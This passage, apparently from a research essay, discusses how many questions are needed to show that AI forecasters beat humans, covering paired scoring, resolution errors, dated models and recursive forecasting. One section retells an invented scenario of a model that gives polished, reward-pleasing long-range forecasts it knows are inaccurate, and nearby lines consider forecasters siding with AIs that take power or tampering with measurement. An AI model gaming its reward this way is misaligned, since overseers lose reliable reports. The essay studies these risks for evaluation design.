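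Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a similar simulation, in which one forecaster always gave the true probability and another was off by 6.5 points on average. After 50 questions, the worse forecaster was ahead about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time.

Readers can roughly check whether a lead in a published comparison could be luck, even if they don't know the true probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that the standard deviation of the difference between two average Brier scores is at most the typical gap between the forecasts divided by √n. With 100 questions and forecasts 10 points apart, that is 0.01, so a lead of less than about 0.02 could easily be luck. A student that gives the true probabilities has an expected lead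 of only 0.01 over people who are 10 points off, so 100 questions will usually be too few.

Estimating PGR takes even more questions. In the second invented example used to introduce it, the best humans scored 0.160, the student 0.155 and the outcome-trained model 0.150, for a PGR of 0.5. Suppose the student's forecasts typically differ from the best humans' by seven percentage points and the average p(1 − p) is about 0.15. After 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on the student's 0.005 lead over the best humans is about 0.0034. Even if the researchers knew the 0.010 gap between the best humans and the outcome-trained model exactly, the PGR could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.84. Narrowing that range to 0.4–0.6 would take more than 11,000 questions.

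### Related questions

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and many are not. In 2024, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox by the end of the year. The answers depend largely on how far the strain spreads, so a forecaster who is right about that will do well on most of the questions. The formula would treat these results as 15 independent pieces of evidence of skill.

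If questions come in groups of m, and the student's gains within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 660 questions become about 1,450 and the 2,640 become about 5,800. Adding more questions to each group helps less and less. At a correlation of 0.3, a group of any size is worth no more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent questions.

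Metaculus deals with this by giving related questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether growth will exceed 1%, 2% or 3%, each has a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). A group of five counts as 2.15 questions in total, close to the 5/2.2 = 2.27 that the formula gives for a correlation of 0.3. Metaculus admits that the weights for questions that are merely similar are a matter of judgment. Weighting can change the results a lot. In September 2024, it moved one bot from 13th to 6th, largely because the bot had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together counted as only 1.5 questions. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

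The same problem affects ordinary AI benchmarks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the nine score gaps between neighboring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test covering 14 subjects. Four gaps were too small for the test to confirm when the calculation treated all questions as independent, and six were too small when it grouped questions by subject.

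In a live test, the answers to seemingly unrelated questions can be correlated because all the questions resolve within the same few months. A war or a stock market crash can change dozens of answers at once, even across different countries and industries. Researchers can reduce this correlation by spreading the forecast dates over several quarters, but they then have to wait longer for results.

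### What 104 football matches can show

The 2026 men's World Cup was an uncontaminated live test of a realistic size. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI systems search the web about 24 hours before each of the 104 matches. Each system gave probabilities for each team winning and for a draw, and placed a virtual bet of up to $100. Bookmakers' odds, with the profit margin removed, served as a fifth forecaster. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all three results, so a forecast that gives each result a one-in-three chance scores 0.667.

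| Forecaster | Three-way Brier score | Most likely result correct | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker | 0.4688 | 68.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 66.4% | −18.1% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 68.3% | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 68.3% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 65.4% | +3.7% |

All four systems picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, and their probabilities correlated with the bookmaker's at 0.97 to 0.99. If a team's chances vary by about 20 points from match to match, these correlations imply that the systems typically differed from the bookmaker by three to five points.

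If a match has chances of 55%, 23% and 22%, and a system moves five points from one team to the other, the difference between its score and the original forecast's has a standard deviation of about 0.08 per match. Averaged over 104 matches, that falls to 0.008, so the study could reliably detect a lead of about 0.022. With a three-point shift, it could detect about 0.013. The gap between the bookmaker's score and Gemini's is 0.014, the widest among the five forecasters, but Gemini's forecasts also differed most from the bookmaker's, so the larger threshold probably applies. The study therefore can't rank the five forecasters. Confirming the bookmaker's lead of 0.0017 over Claude would take about 6,500 matches, or more than 60 World Cups, even with the three-point shift.

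Ding and colleagues conclude that the systems differ sharply as bettors even though they predict alike. Claude bet against the bookmaker's favorite 58% of the time and Grok only 5%, so their betting habits clearly differ. Their profits are much weaker evidence of a difference. Claude won a third of its 73 bets, and its winning bets paid about $2.50 per dollar staked. If its stakes were equal, the standard error of its return would be about 14 percentage points, so its 18% loss could easily be bad luck. Grok's 10% gain is about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

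We would learn almost nothing from a weak-supervision test on these matches, because the student, its supervisor and the best humans would all be reading the same odds. The bookmaker also had a slight disadvantage, since its odds for the knockout matches were opening odds and the AI systems could use later team news.

### Wrong and ambiguous resolutions

A test that needs thousands of questions can't rely on people to write and resolve them all. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by FutureSearch in which AI agents do both. The agents started from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts, searched the web and proposed 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each question was precise, non-trivial and possible to resolve, and 1,499 passed. These covered events between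 October and December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro resolved them, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled disagreements.

An expert then resolved 100 questions by hand and found that three had no valid answer and should have been annulled. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped publication of the data. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all the questions should be annulled, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, because the 95% interval for the estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate.

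The expert also found that the automated resolvers had answered two questions wrongly and failed to annul two others. A 2% rate of wrong answers can badly distort a comparison on near-certain questions. If 2% of the recorded outcomes are wrong at random, events with a 95% chance appear to happen 93.2% of the time. If people say 90% and the student correctly says 95%, the student's expected gain then drops from 0.0025 to 0.0007, and the number of questions needed to detect it rises from about 600 to about 10,000. If 4% are wrong, the people have the better expected score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes more generally that honest forecasts may no longer get the best expected score when labels are wrong. A 2% error rate does less damage for an event with a 70% chance that people put at 60%, raising the number of questions needed from 660 to about 950.

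Real resolution errors are not random. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organizations connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. A student built on the same model as the resolver might make the same mistakes and get credit for them. In FutureSearch's own comparison, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate forecaster, scoring 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5, but the resolvers were also mostly Gemini 3 Pro. Shared errors could explain part of that lead, though probably not all of it.

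Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so checking 1,000 would take about 217 hours. Researchers can save time by checking the questions where two forecasters disagree most, because a wrongly recorded outcome changes the difference between their scores by twice the gap between their forecasts. That change is 0.6 if the forecasts are 30 points apart and 0.04 if they are two points apart. The person checking should not know which forecaster a correction would help.

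### Questions that separate nobody

Twenty-nine percent of FutureSearch's questions resolved yes. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no. A forecaster who knows this pattern can do well on such questions without understanding the individual plans.

The average forecast of the models in their comparison was between 37% and 42%, around 10 points too high. Lowering every forecast by 10 points would improve the Brier score by roughly 0.1², or 0.01, which is twice the student's lead in the second invented example. If people expect delays, a student can easily learn this correction from human labels, which is another reason to include the recalibrated controls.

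In a study of 3,000 Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues found that always forecasting the actual frequency of yes answers scored 0.216 on the later half of the questions. The four Claude models beat this score by 0.024 to 0.033, so more than half of their improvement over always forecasting 50% required no information about individual questions. Qwen2.5-32B beat the frequency forecast by 0.006, which could be chance, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did worse than it.

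The mix of topics can affect scores more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, a much wider gap than between any two Claude models overall. Researchers should therefore compare the student with people overall and on each topic that has enough questions. On geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, but that large gap is based on only 34 questions.

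Near-certain questions also provide little evidence, because forecasters tend to agree on them. They make up about half of ForecastBench's market questions. If the student and the people give identical forecasts on half the questions, the researchers need twice as many questions in total.

Rare events can matter a great deal, but the Brier score hardly rewards skill at forecasting them. Forecasting 5% for an event with a 1% chance adds an average penalty of 0.0016, less than a sixth of the 0.01 penalty for forecasting 50% for an event with a 60% chance. Under logarithmic scoring, the penalty for the rare-event error is slightly larger than for the other. *Pitfalls* recommends reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together. Researchers should still name one of them in advance as the main measure, so that they can't pick whichever favors the student.

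### What the remedies cost

The table shows how the number of questions needed depends on the design. In every row except the last, people forecast 60% for events with a true chance of 70%.

| Design | Questions needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Student and people answer different questions | 3,300 each | Question sets may differ in difficulty |
| Both answer the same questions | 660 | People have to answer every test question |
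| Same questions, scored against a later market price | 380 | The market's errors count as the truth |
| Same questions, all with a 20-point error by people | 165 | The result covers only such questions |

The most important remedy is paired scoring, which means scoring all forecasters on the same questions, because it cancels much of the luck they share. Using this method on about 1,500 questions, Li and colleagues could confirm that Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, but a 0.004 difference between two versions of Sonnet could have been chance.

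**Difficulty adjustment** is useful when forecasters have answered different questions. ForecastBench subtracts the market's score on market questions, and on dataset questions it estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. *An IRT forecasting model* applies a similar idea from educational testing and also estimates how sharply each question separates good forecasters from bad ones.

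These methods assume that skill differences are about the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that this is not true on ForecastBench. When the market's Brier score on a question rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so subtracting the market's score favors anyone who happened to get hard questions. Adjustment still makes rankings much more accurate. In the benchmark's own simulations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

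The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in 2025 that its rankings become less certain as forecasters have fewer questions in common. A weak-supervision test can avoid most of this uncertainty. If people can't answer all the questions, each person can answer a random subset, and the researchers can compare the student with people on the questions they answered.

**Numerical questions** give more information per event than yes-or-no questions. A question about whether inflation will exceed 3% resolves the same way at 3.1% and 9%, while a forecast of the inflation rate itself is scored differently in the two cases. Suppose a quantity has a bell-shaped distribution, and the student predicts its average correctly while people are off by a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting the difference takes about 500 numerical questions, or about 800 yes-or-no questions with the threshold at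 the middle of the distribution. If the threshold is two standard deviations from the middle, it takes thousands of yes-or-no questions.

The savings apply only to quantities, so they don't help with questions about coups or court rulings. A few extreme values can dominate the average error, and researchers would have to collect new human forecasts to use as labels. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that it would add questions of this type to ForecastBench in the autumn.

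**Scoring against a later market price** replaces the outcome with a less noisy estimate. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves that a substitute for the outcome preserves the ranking of forecasts if it is right on average, and makes the comparison more precise if it also varies less. Suppose an event has a 70% chance on the forecast date, and a month later the market price has moved to either 90% or 10%. If prices are right on average, the price moves to 90% three times in four. The price then has a variance of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the outcome, so the table shows 380 questions instead of 660. A price taken a week after the forecast would vary even less, so the test would need fewer questions.

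Markets and people may share the same mistakes, so scoring against prices can favor the human simulator over a more accurate student. Suppose people say 60%, the student correctly says 70%, and the later price averages 62%. The people are closer to the price, and their squared error is lower by 0.0064 − 0.0004 = 0.006 per question. A slide presentation by ForecastBench (2025) describes a sensible compromise, which is to score market questions against the crowd's forecast until they resolve and against the outcome afterwards. Prices can give an early indication, but a claim of beyond-human judgment requires the outcomes.

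More questions are now fairly cheap to produce. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one, and generating them costs far less than forecasting them at expert level. The human baseline is more expensive, because ten people spending 15 minutes each on 1,500 questions would need 3,750 hours in total.

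Researchers can use that time better by choosing questions on which the student and people disagree. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest something similar for comparing agents with markets. The selection is fair if it happens before any outcome is known, but it requires two groups of people. If researchers ask one person 5,000 questions and keep those on which that person and the student disagree most, many will be questions that the person misread, and the student will beat that person easily. The human forecasts used for scoring should therefore come from a new group that has not seen the first person's answers. The result then applies only to questions on which the student and people disagree, so the researchers should also score a random sample of the rest.

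### Fixing the analysis in advance

If researchers test enough forecasters, some will do well by luck. Metaculus gives the example of tossing 100 fair coins five times each, about three of which will land heads every time. Suppose researchers train 20 students with different settings, and all are exactly as accurate as the best humans. If their results were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one appeared significantly better than the humans at the usual 5% level. Dividing the 5% by the number of students tested corrects for this, but it raises the number of questions needed from 660 to about 1,250.

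Testing only one student, chosen on separate questions, needs fewer test questions than testing several. Metaculus does this with its bot team. Picking the top scorer after the test is unreliable. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, questions the assumption that the winner of a large tournament will be one of its most accurate forecasters.

The date of the analysis also needs to be set in advance. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only one of them was still ahead in mid-April, after more questions had resolved. More AI systems had pulled ahead by July, but anyone who checked the leaderboard every night and announced the first favorable result would have had to retract it within weeks. Researchers should also wait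 for each question's scheduled date before scoring it. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as yes, so scoring early resolutions favors forecasters who say yes too often.

Other choices can also change the result, such as which questions form a group, how to treat annulled questions, and which statistical test to use. In 2024, Metaculus compared its leading bot with the professionals on the equivalent of 47 independent questions. A t-test, which estimates the margin of error from the spread of the scores, put the bot's average lead between −14 and 28 points. Bootstrapping, which redraws the questions at random many times and recalculates the average, put it between −8 and 20. Both ranges include zero, so neither method showed that the bot was better. Before the results were in, Metaculus chose the t-test for its final comparison because it was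 more conservative.

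## Long horizons and questions that never resolve

A test that needs hundreds or thousands of resolved questions is much easier to run on events that settle within weeks. If researchers began a five-year live test today, they would score it in late 2031, when hardly anybody will still be using the model. Long-range questions are also less independent. A decade contains 120 months but only two non-overlapping five-year periods, and a recession in either one would affect many of its answers at once.

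Forecasting also gets harder further into the future. When Chandak and colleagues split their test questions by month, from May to August 2025, the models' accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened. Distant questions are harder for people too, so this decline alone wouldn't undermine the method. It would be a problem if a student that beats people at 30 days lost to them at three years.

### Why short-range skill may not carry over

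Some forecasting errors are tiny over short horizons and large over long ones. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling in any given month, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%. On one-month questions, this error adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, and by the earlier formula it would take about 6,000 questions to detect. Over five years, the true chance is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or 70%, and the forecaster's estimate is 45%. The same error then adds 0.062, which would take about 100 independent questions to detect.

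*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives two reasons why even superforecasters may be poorly suited to distant questions. They get few chances to make a long-range prediction, see the result and improve. They may also pick up habits that work only at short range, such as expecting things to change more slowly than most people think.

There is some evidence of this in trained models. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compares a 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task with GLM-5.3, a larger model without that training. The trained model scored higher on short horizons (56.4 points to 48.9) but lower on long ones (52.3 to 57.4). The models differ in more than their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. But testing only on short horizons would have favored the model that did worse on long ones.

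### Answers that only look good

A model may also handle distant questions differently because of how its developers rewarded it. *Recursive forecasting*, Arun's 2026 post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, imagines a model called Requiem in August 2032. Its forecasts for the next week or two are extremely well calibrated, and at one month it is noticeably better than the best superforecasters. A user then asks it about a presidential election three months away. Its reasoning is more polished than in its short-range forecasts, which tend to be drier and more hedged. Over the following weeks, events depart from that reasoning, even on intermediate developments that Requiem, judging by its record, could have foreseen.

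Arun's explanation is that developers always rewarded Requiem soon after it answered. Real outcomes could decide the reward only for events within about a month, so a reward model immediately graded forecasts of anything later. Requiem therefore learned to forecast accurately up to about a month ahead, but beyond that it learned to give answers that impressed the reward model, even though it was largely capable of good long-range forecasts.

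The story is invented, and Arun reports no experiment. It still raises a serious worry for an elicitation test, because Requiem would pass any version of the test with a 30-day horizon. The worry is somewhat weaker for the student in a weak-supervision test. Its labels are human forecasts at every horizon, so this part of its training gives it no reason to treat distant questions differently. However, the developer may have trained the student on short-range outcomes before the researchers received it.

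Researchers could look for this pattern without waiting for the election. They would ask the model which developments its three-month forecast implies for the coming month, then ask for a one-month forecast of the same developments in a separate conversation. If the answers differ widely, the three-month forecast doesn't reflect what the model can foresee.

### Recursive forecasting

Arun's proposal replaces the three-month forecast with a chain of one-month forecasts. Each forecast predicts the next one, and the last predicts the event.

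| Date | What the model predicts | What its answer is scored against |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will say on 7 September | The September answer |
| 7 September | What it will say on 7 October | The October answer |
| 7 October | Who will win the election | The result on 7 November |

Suppose the model gives a candidate a 55% chance in August, 60% in September and 70% in October, and the candidate wins. If each forecast is scored against the next one, and the last against the outcome, the squared errors are 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.09. The model receives each one within a month or so of answering.

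Working backward from October shows why this should produce honest forecasts. In October, the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting its actual probability. In September, the best prediction of the October answer is its expected value. If the coming month's news is equally likely to move the right forecast to 80% or 40%, that expected value is 60%, which is also the right September forecast of the election. The same reasoning applies in August. A model trained to maximize only its next reward therefore has an incentive to forecast accurately an event three months away.

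The arithmetic is nearly the same as in temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique that moves each estimate toward the one that follows it. With no reward until the end, the August forecast V(Aug) changes by

α × (V(Sep) − V(Aug))

where α sets the size of the step. The purpose is different, though. Temporal difference learning teaches a system to predict better, while Arun mainly wants to change what the model expects to be rewarded for. The scheme might then work fairly well as soon as the developers explain it, before any training.

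A consistent bias can grow along the chain. Suppose a bias toward optimistic answers leads the model to maximize −(f − q)² + bf, where f is its forecast, q is the answer it expects to give next time and b is the strength of the bias. The best choice is f = q + b/2. If b is 0.04, each link adds two percentage points, so three links add six and twelve add 24. Arun notes that the bias compounds exponentially if the model expects logarithmic scoring. Ignorance about the election, however, adds error only once, whatever the length of the chain. Training should reduce the bias, because each month's forecast is two points higher than the next and the model loses reward for the difference.

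### Where the proposal breaks down

The chain of forecasts needs to end in a real outcome, because otherwise a model could forecast 50% every month and never be penalized. So the method rewards accuracy about an event five years away, but researchers still have to wait five years to find out whether the forecasts were accurate.

The developers also have to stay in control of the rewards until then, so Arun warns against relying on the method to forecast whether AI systems will take power from people. A forecaster might reason that the AIs in charge afterwards would decide its reward, and give the answer they would prefer. Arun suggests asking instead about measurable warning signs that would appear well before a takeover.

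Even when developers are honest, a forecaster can be rewarded for predicting the result of a bad measurement. Suppose the question is which technique for detecting misaligned AI will prove most effective, and researchers measure this on models they have deliberately made misaligned. The forecaster earns its reward by naming the technique that will do best on those models, even if it expects that technique to miss misalignment that arises on its own. Similarly, in the vault example, a forecaster could be rewarded for correctly predicting misleading camera footage.

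Forecasts can also influence events. In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask one system whether their rivals will stay cautious over the next six months. It forecasts that most will speed up. Each company then decides that it can't risk holding back, and speeds up. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance of a race if the published forecast is 30%, and a 90% chance if it is 90%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09, so scoring on outcomes rewards the forecast that makes a race more likely.

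In a test, researchers can keep forecasts from affecting outcomes by sealing the forecasts until the questions resolve, but people who want to act on a forecast can't do that. Arun mentions two remedies: asking for forecasts of a world without the forecaster, and building models that ignore how their predictions affect other people's behavior. Both have problems, according to Arun.

The model must also believe that developers will score it as promised, or it may go back to giving answers that look good now. Arun expects the forecasts to become much less reliable if developers train another AI system to obtain favorable forecasts, since that system could learn to tamper with the measurement. The method also suits only models that pursue reward or something close to it, because a model that aims to please the reader would keep doing so.

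### Models with an old training cutoff

A reader of Arun's post on the forum LessWrong suggested another approach, which is to train a model only on old text and test it on the years of later events whose outcomes are already known. A model with a 2015 cutoff could forecast events in 2020, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. They could also use old human forecasts. Halawi and colleagues collected millions of these, made between 2015 and 2024, which could serve as weak labels and as a human baseline.

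*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* points out that older models allow more training questions but that models with newer knowledge predict better. Researchers who insist on a strict cutoff lose even more predictive ability, because they have to train from scratch on text with reliable dates, which is much scarcer.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of chat models with yearly training-data cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The base models were trained on 70 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about a thirty-first as many as a modern model of similar size. In comparisons with that modern model, an automatic judge preferred the 1999 model's answers 12.6% of the time and the 2024 model's 16.8% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality.

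None of these models could name a president elected after its cutoff, which He and colleagues take as a sign that nothing leaked. But the models also got 16 of 83 answers wrong about elections before their cutoffs, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model never saw the result. In their trading experiment, a portfolio based on a dated model's reading of the news had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.95, against 1.76 for a modern model. So at least 54% of the modern model's apparent skill doesn't depend on foreknowledge. The rest could come from leaked knowledge or greater ability, and the experiment can't separate them.

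Models trained on date-filtered text improve when they have more of it. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion date-filtered tokens. This substantially narrowed the gap to models trained without a date limit, though a gap remained on several tasks.

Moving the training cutoff back a century lowers a model's performance much more. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on text up to 1913. It correctly answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth of its size, got 50.8%, and the modern Qwen3-4B got 77.4%.

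The largest model of this kind whose builders have measured its view of the future is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text up to the end of 1930. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measures how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events are to the model. Surprise rose after the cutoff, particularly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Levine and colleagues hope to measure how forecasting decays with horizon, but this test doesn't score forecasts. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers cast doubt on a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. The cutoff is also imperfect, since Levine and colleagues found some details of the Second World War and the United Nations in the model's knowledge.

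On a narrow task, an old pretraining cutoff may barely reduce accuracy. Vatsal (2026), in *NoLBERT Calls It*, pretrained a model on text from 1976 to 1995, adapted it to company earnings calls up to 2023, and used it to forecast which words executives would say on calls in 2025 and 2026. On 70,231 prediction-market contracts, it did as well as models pretrained on modern text. A week before each call, combining its forecasts with the market price improved the price's Brier score by 2.3%. By the hour of the call, the forecasts no longer improved on the price, so their value depended on the horizon even within one week.

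None of the general-purpose dated models is likely to beat good human forecasters, so they can't directly show beyond-human judgment. They could show how weak supervision changes as questions resolve further past the cutoff. Researchers would use a dated model as the student and a much smaller one with the same cutoff as the supervisor, then measure PGR on questions that resolve one month, one year and five years after the cutoff. With a separate model for each year, they could repeat the experiment from different starting dates so that the result didn't depend on a single decade.

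### Questions that waiting won't settle

Some questions never resolve. A conditional question, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, resolves only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, researchers need about 6,600 questions to get the 660 resolved ones in the earlier example, and people have to forecast all 6,600.

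Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand the concept. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months. Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a service that forecasts both branches together to keep them coherent.

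Causal questions are harder still, because an accurate conditional forecast can lead to the wrong decision. In Alexander's example, a bad economy helps the opposition win and persists after the election. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the vote. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad 60% of the time and a good one turns bad 20% of the time. The chance of a bad economy afterwards is then 47% if the Democrats win and 30% if they lose, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

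The difference disappears when we compare only cases with the same starting economy. Researchers at the institute suggested to Alexander that AI forecasters could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a model. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a variable that matters.

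Supervisors most need help with evaluative questions, such as whether a million lines of code are safe or whether a plan for controlling an AI system is good. Researchers can turn part of such a question into a forecast, for example by asking whether anyone will report a serious flaw within a year. However, code or a plan with a flaw that nobody finds would then count as safe. Asking what a panel of experts will conclude in five years gives a question that resolves clearly, but it rewards predicting the experts, which is what a human simulator does.

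### Testing causal forecasts in a game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the institute's benchmark built on Freeciv, a free strategy game in the style of *Civilization*. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60, including each civilization's treasury, cities and technology, and predict the state of the game at 30-turn intervals up to turn 270. The researchers continue the game and score the answers immediately. Because it is a computer game, they can also change one thing and play the same history again.

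Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 when forecasting 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. At the two longer distances they did worse than if they had always answered 50%, which scores 0.25. They scored almost perfectly on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had no difficulty reading the reports.

For causal questions, the researchers copy the saved game, make a change such as switching one civilization's government to a republic, and play on from there. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the ordinary questions, 0.165 when the questions had conditional wording but nothing had changed, and 0.360 when there was a real switch to a republic. The higher score after a real switch fits the institute's earlier finding about conditional questions, and the wording alone can't explain it. Lee and colleagues call these pilots demonstrations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

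They also suggest replaying each game many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event happened. This would remove most of the luck in single outcomes. With 100 replays per question, the earlier example would need about seven questions instead of 660, if people made the same error on each.

It is less clear how well scores in a game predict forecasting skill in the real world. Across 30 models, scores on the game's yes-or-no questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real dataset questions. Their correlation with a general index of AI ability was 0.48, so the link to ForecastBench may only reflect that more capable models do better at most things. Freeciv's rules are fixed and its computer opponents follow simple scripts, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill may not transfer to worlds where opponents adapt.

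### Forecasting science and AI progress

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether skill at one kind of question carries over to another. Its 17,429 questions are based on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some ask which of four technical approaches will work, some whether a specific result will appear by a given date, and some when it will appear. A fourth type asks the model to propose its own method. The table covers events after each model's cutoff.

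| Model | Right approach (chance is 25%) | Whether it will happen (chance is 50%) | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 35.9 months late |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.6% | 52.6% | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4.9 months late |

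The models differed widely in how well they picked the right approach but hardly at all in how well they judged whether a result would appear. Llama 3.3 was the worst at picking the approach and the best at predicting dates. GPT-5.4 scored 5.04 out of 10 on proposing a method, and its proposals were usually plausible but seldom close to what the scientists had done.

These results support caution about transfer, but less strongly than they appear to. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50%, no better than chance, on whether results would appear when the events fell inside its training period. Its training data may have covered those results, so the wording of the questions may be as much of an obstacle as predicting the future. One question asks whether a method will show that a certain kind of opioid strengthens pain relief in mice without added side effects. Wu and colleagues created questions with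 the answer no by altering real claims, and an altered claim can sound just as likely as the real one.

The forecast dates could also look late because the set contains only advances that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 48 months, so an honest forecaster names month 24. If researchers keep only the advances that arrive in the first 12 months, the average arrival is around month 6, and the honest forecaster looks 18 months late.

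Wu and colleagues also gave people the same background material as GPT-4o for 100 advances in AI. The people were right 73.0% of the time on whether a result would appear, compared with 52.5% for the model. But the people answered after many of the events had taken place, and the only safeguard against their already knowing the outcome was an instruction to skip anything they recognized. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026.

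Selection can't explain every late forecast. Wu and colleagues told models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents using computers, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had forecast. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI did solve one. A single miss like this could be luck, but repeated misses in the same direction are hard to explain that way. Alexander notes that some experts deny that there is a problem.

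Under weak supervision, a student trained on human forecasts of AI progress will also learn to predict that progress too late. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a standing panel of more than 330 experts, along with 60 superforecasters, who have answered questions such as when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. These are the people best placed to supply a human baseline, and their dated answers will let researchers score models' long-range forecasts against theirs as the years pass.

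### From questions that resolve to questions that don't

A result on questions that resolve soon may carry over to long-horizon and unresolvable questions because they require some of the same skills. A forecaster needs to look up how often something has happened, weigh conflicting reports and avoid overconfidence at any horizon. The forecasting model that Chandak and colleagues trained also became better calibrated on tests of general facts and science, which is evidence that some of these skills are general. If a student has learned from the same kind of human label throughout, those labels also don't distinguish questions that will resolve from questions that won't.

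Performance on questions that resolve may not carry over to questions that never do, because a model can often tell which ones anyone will check. It could report its own estimate of next month's inflation figure and a reassuring human opinion on whether a safety plan will work, and every resolved question would count in its favor. Even among questions that resolve, Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that models' forecasting ability varies sharply with the subject and with how the prompt frames the question. In the work of Chandak and colleagues, skill didn't transfer even from open-ended questions to yes-or-no ones, so there is little reason to assume that it transfers from interest rates to the safety of a plan. Researchers can apply consistency tests to distant events, as *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) does with stock returns several years ahead,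 but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

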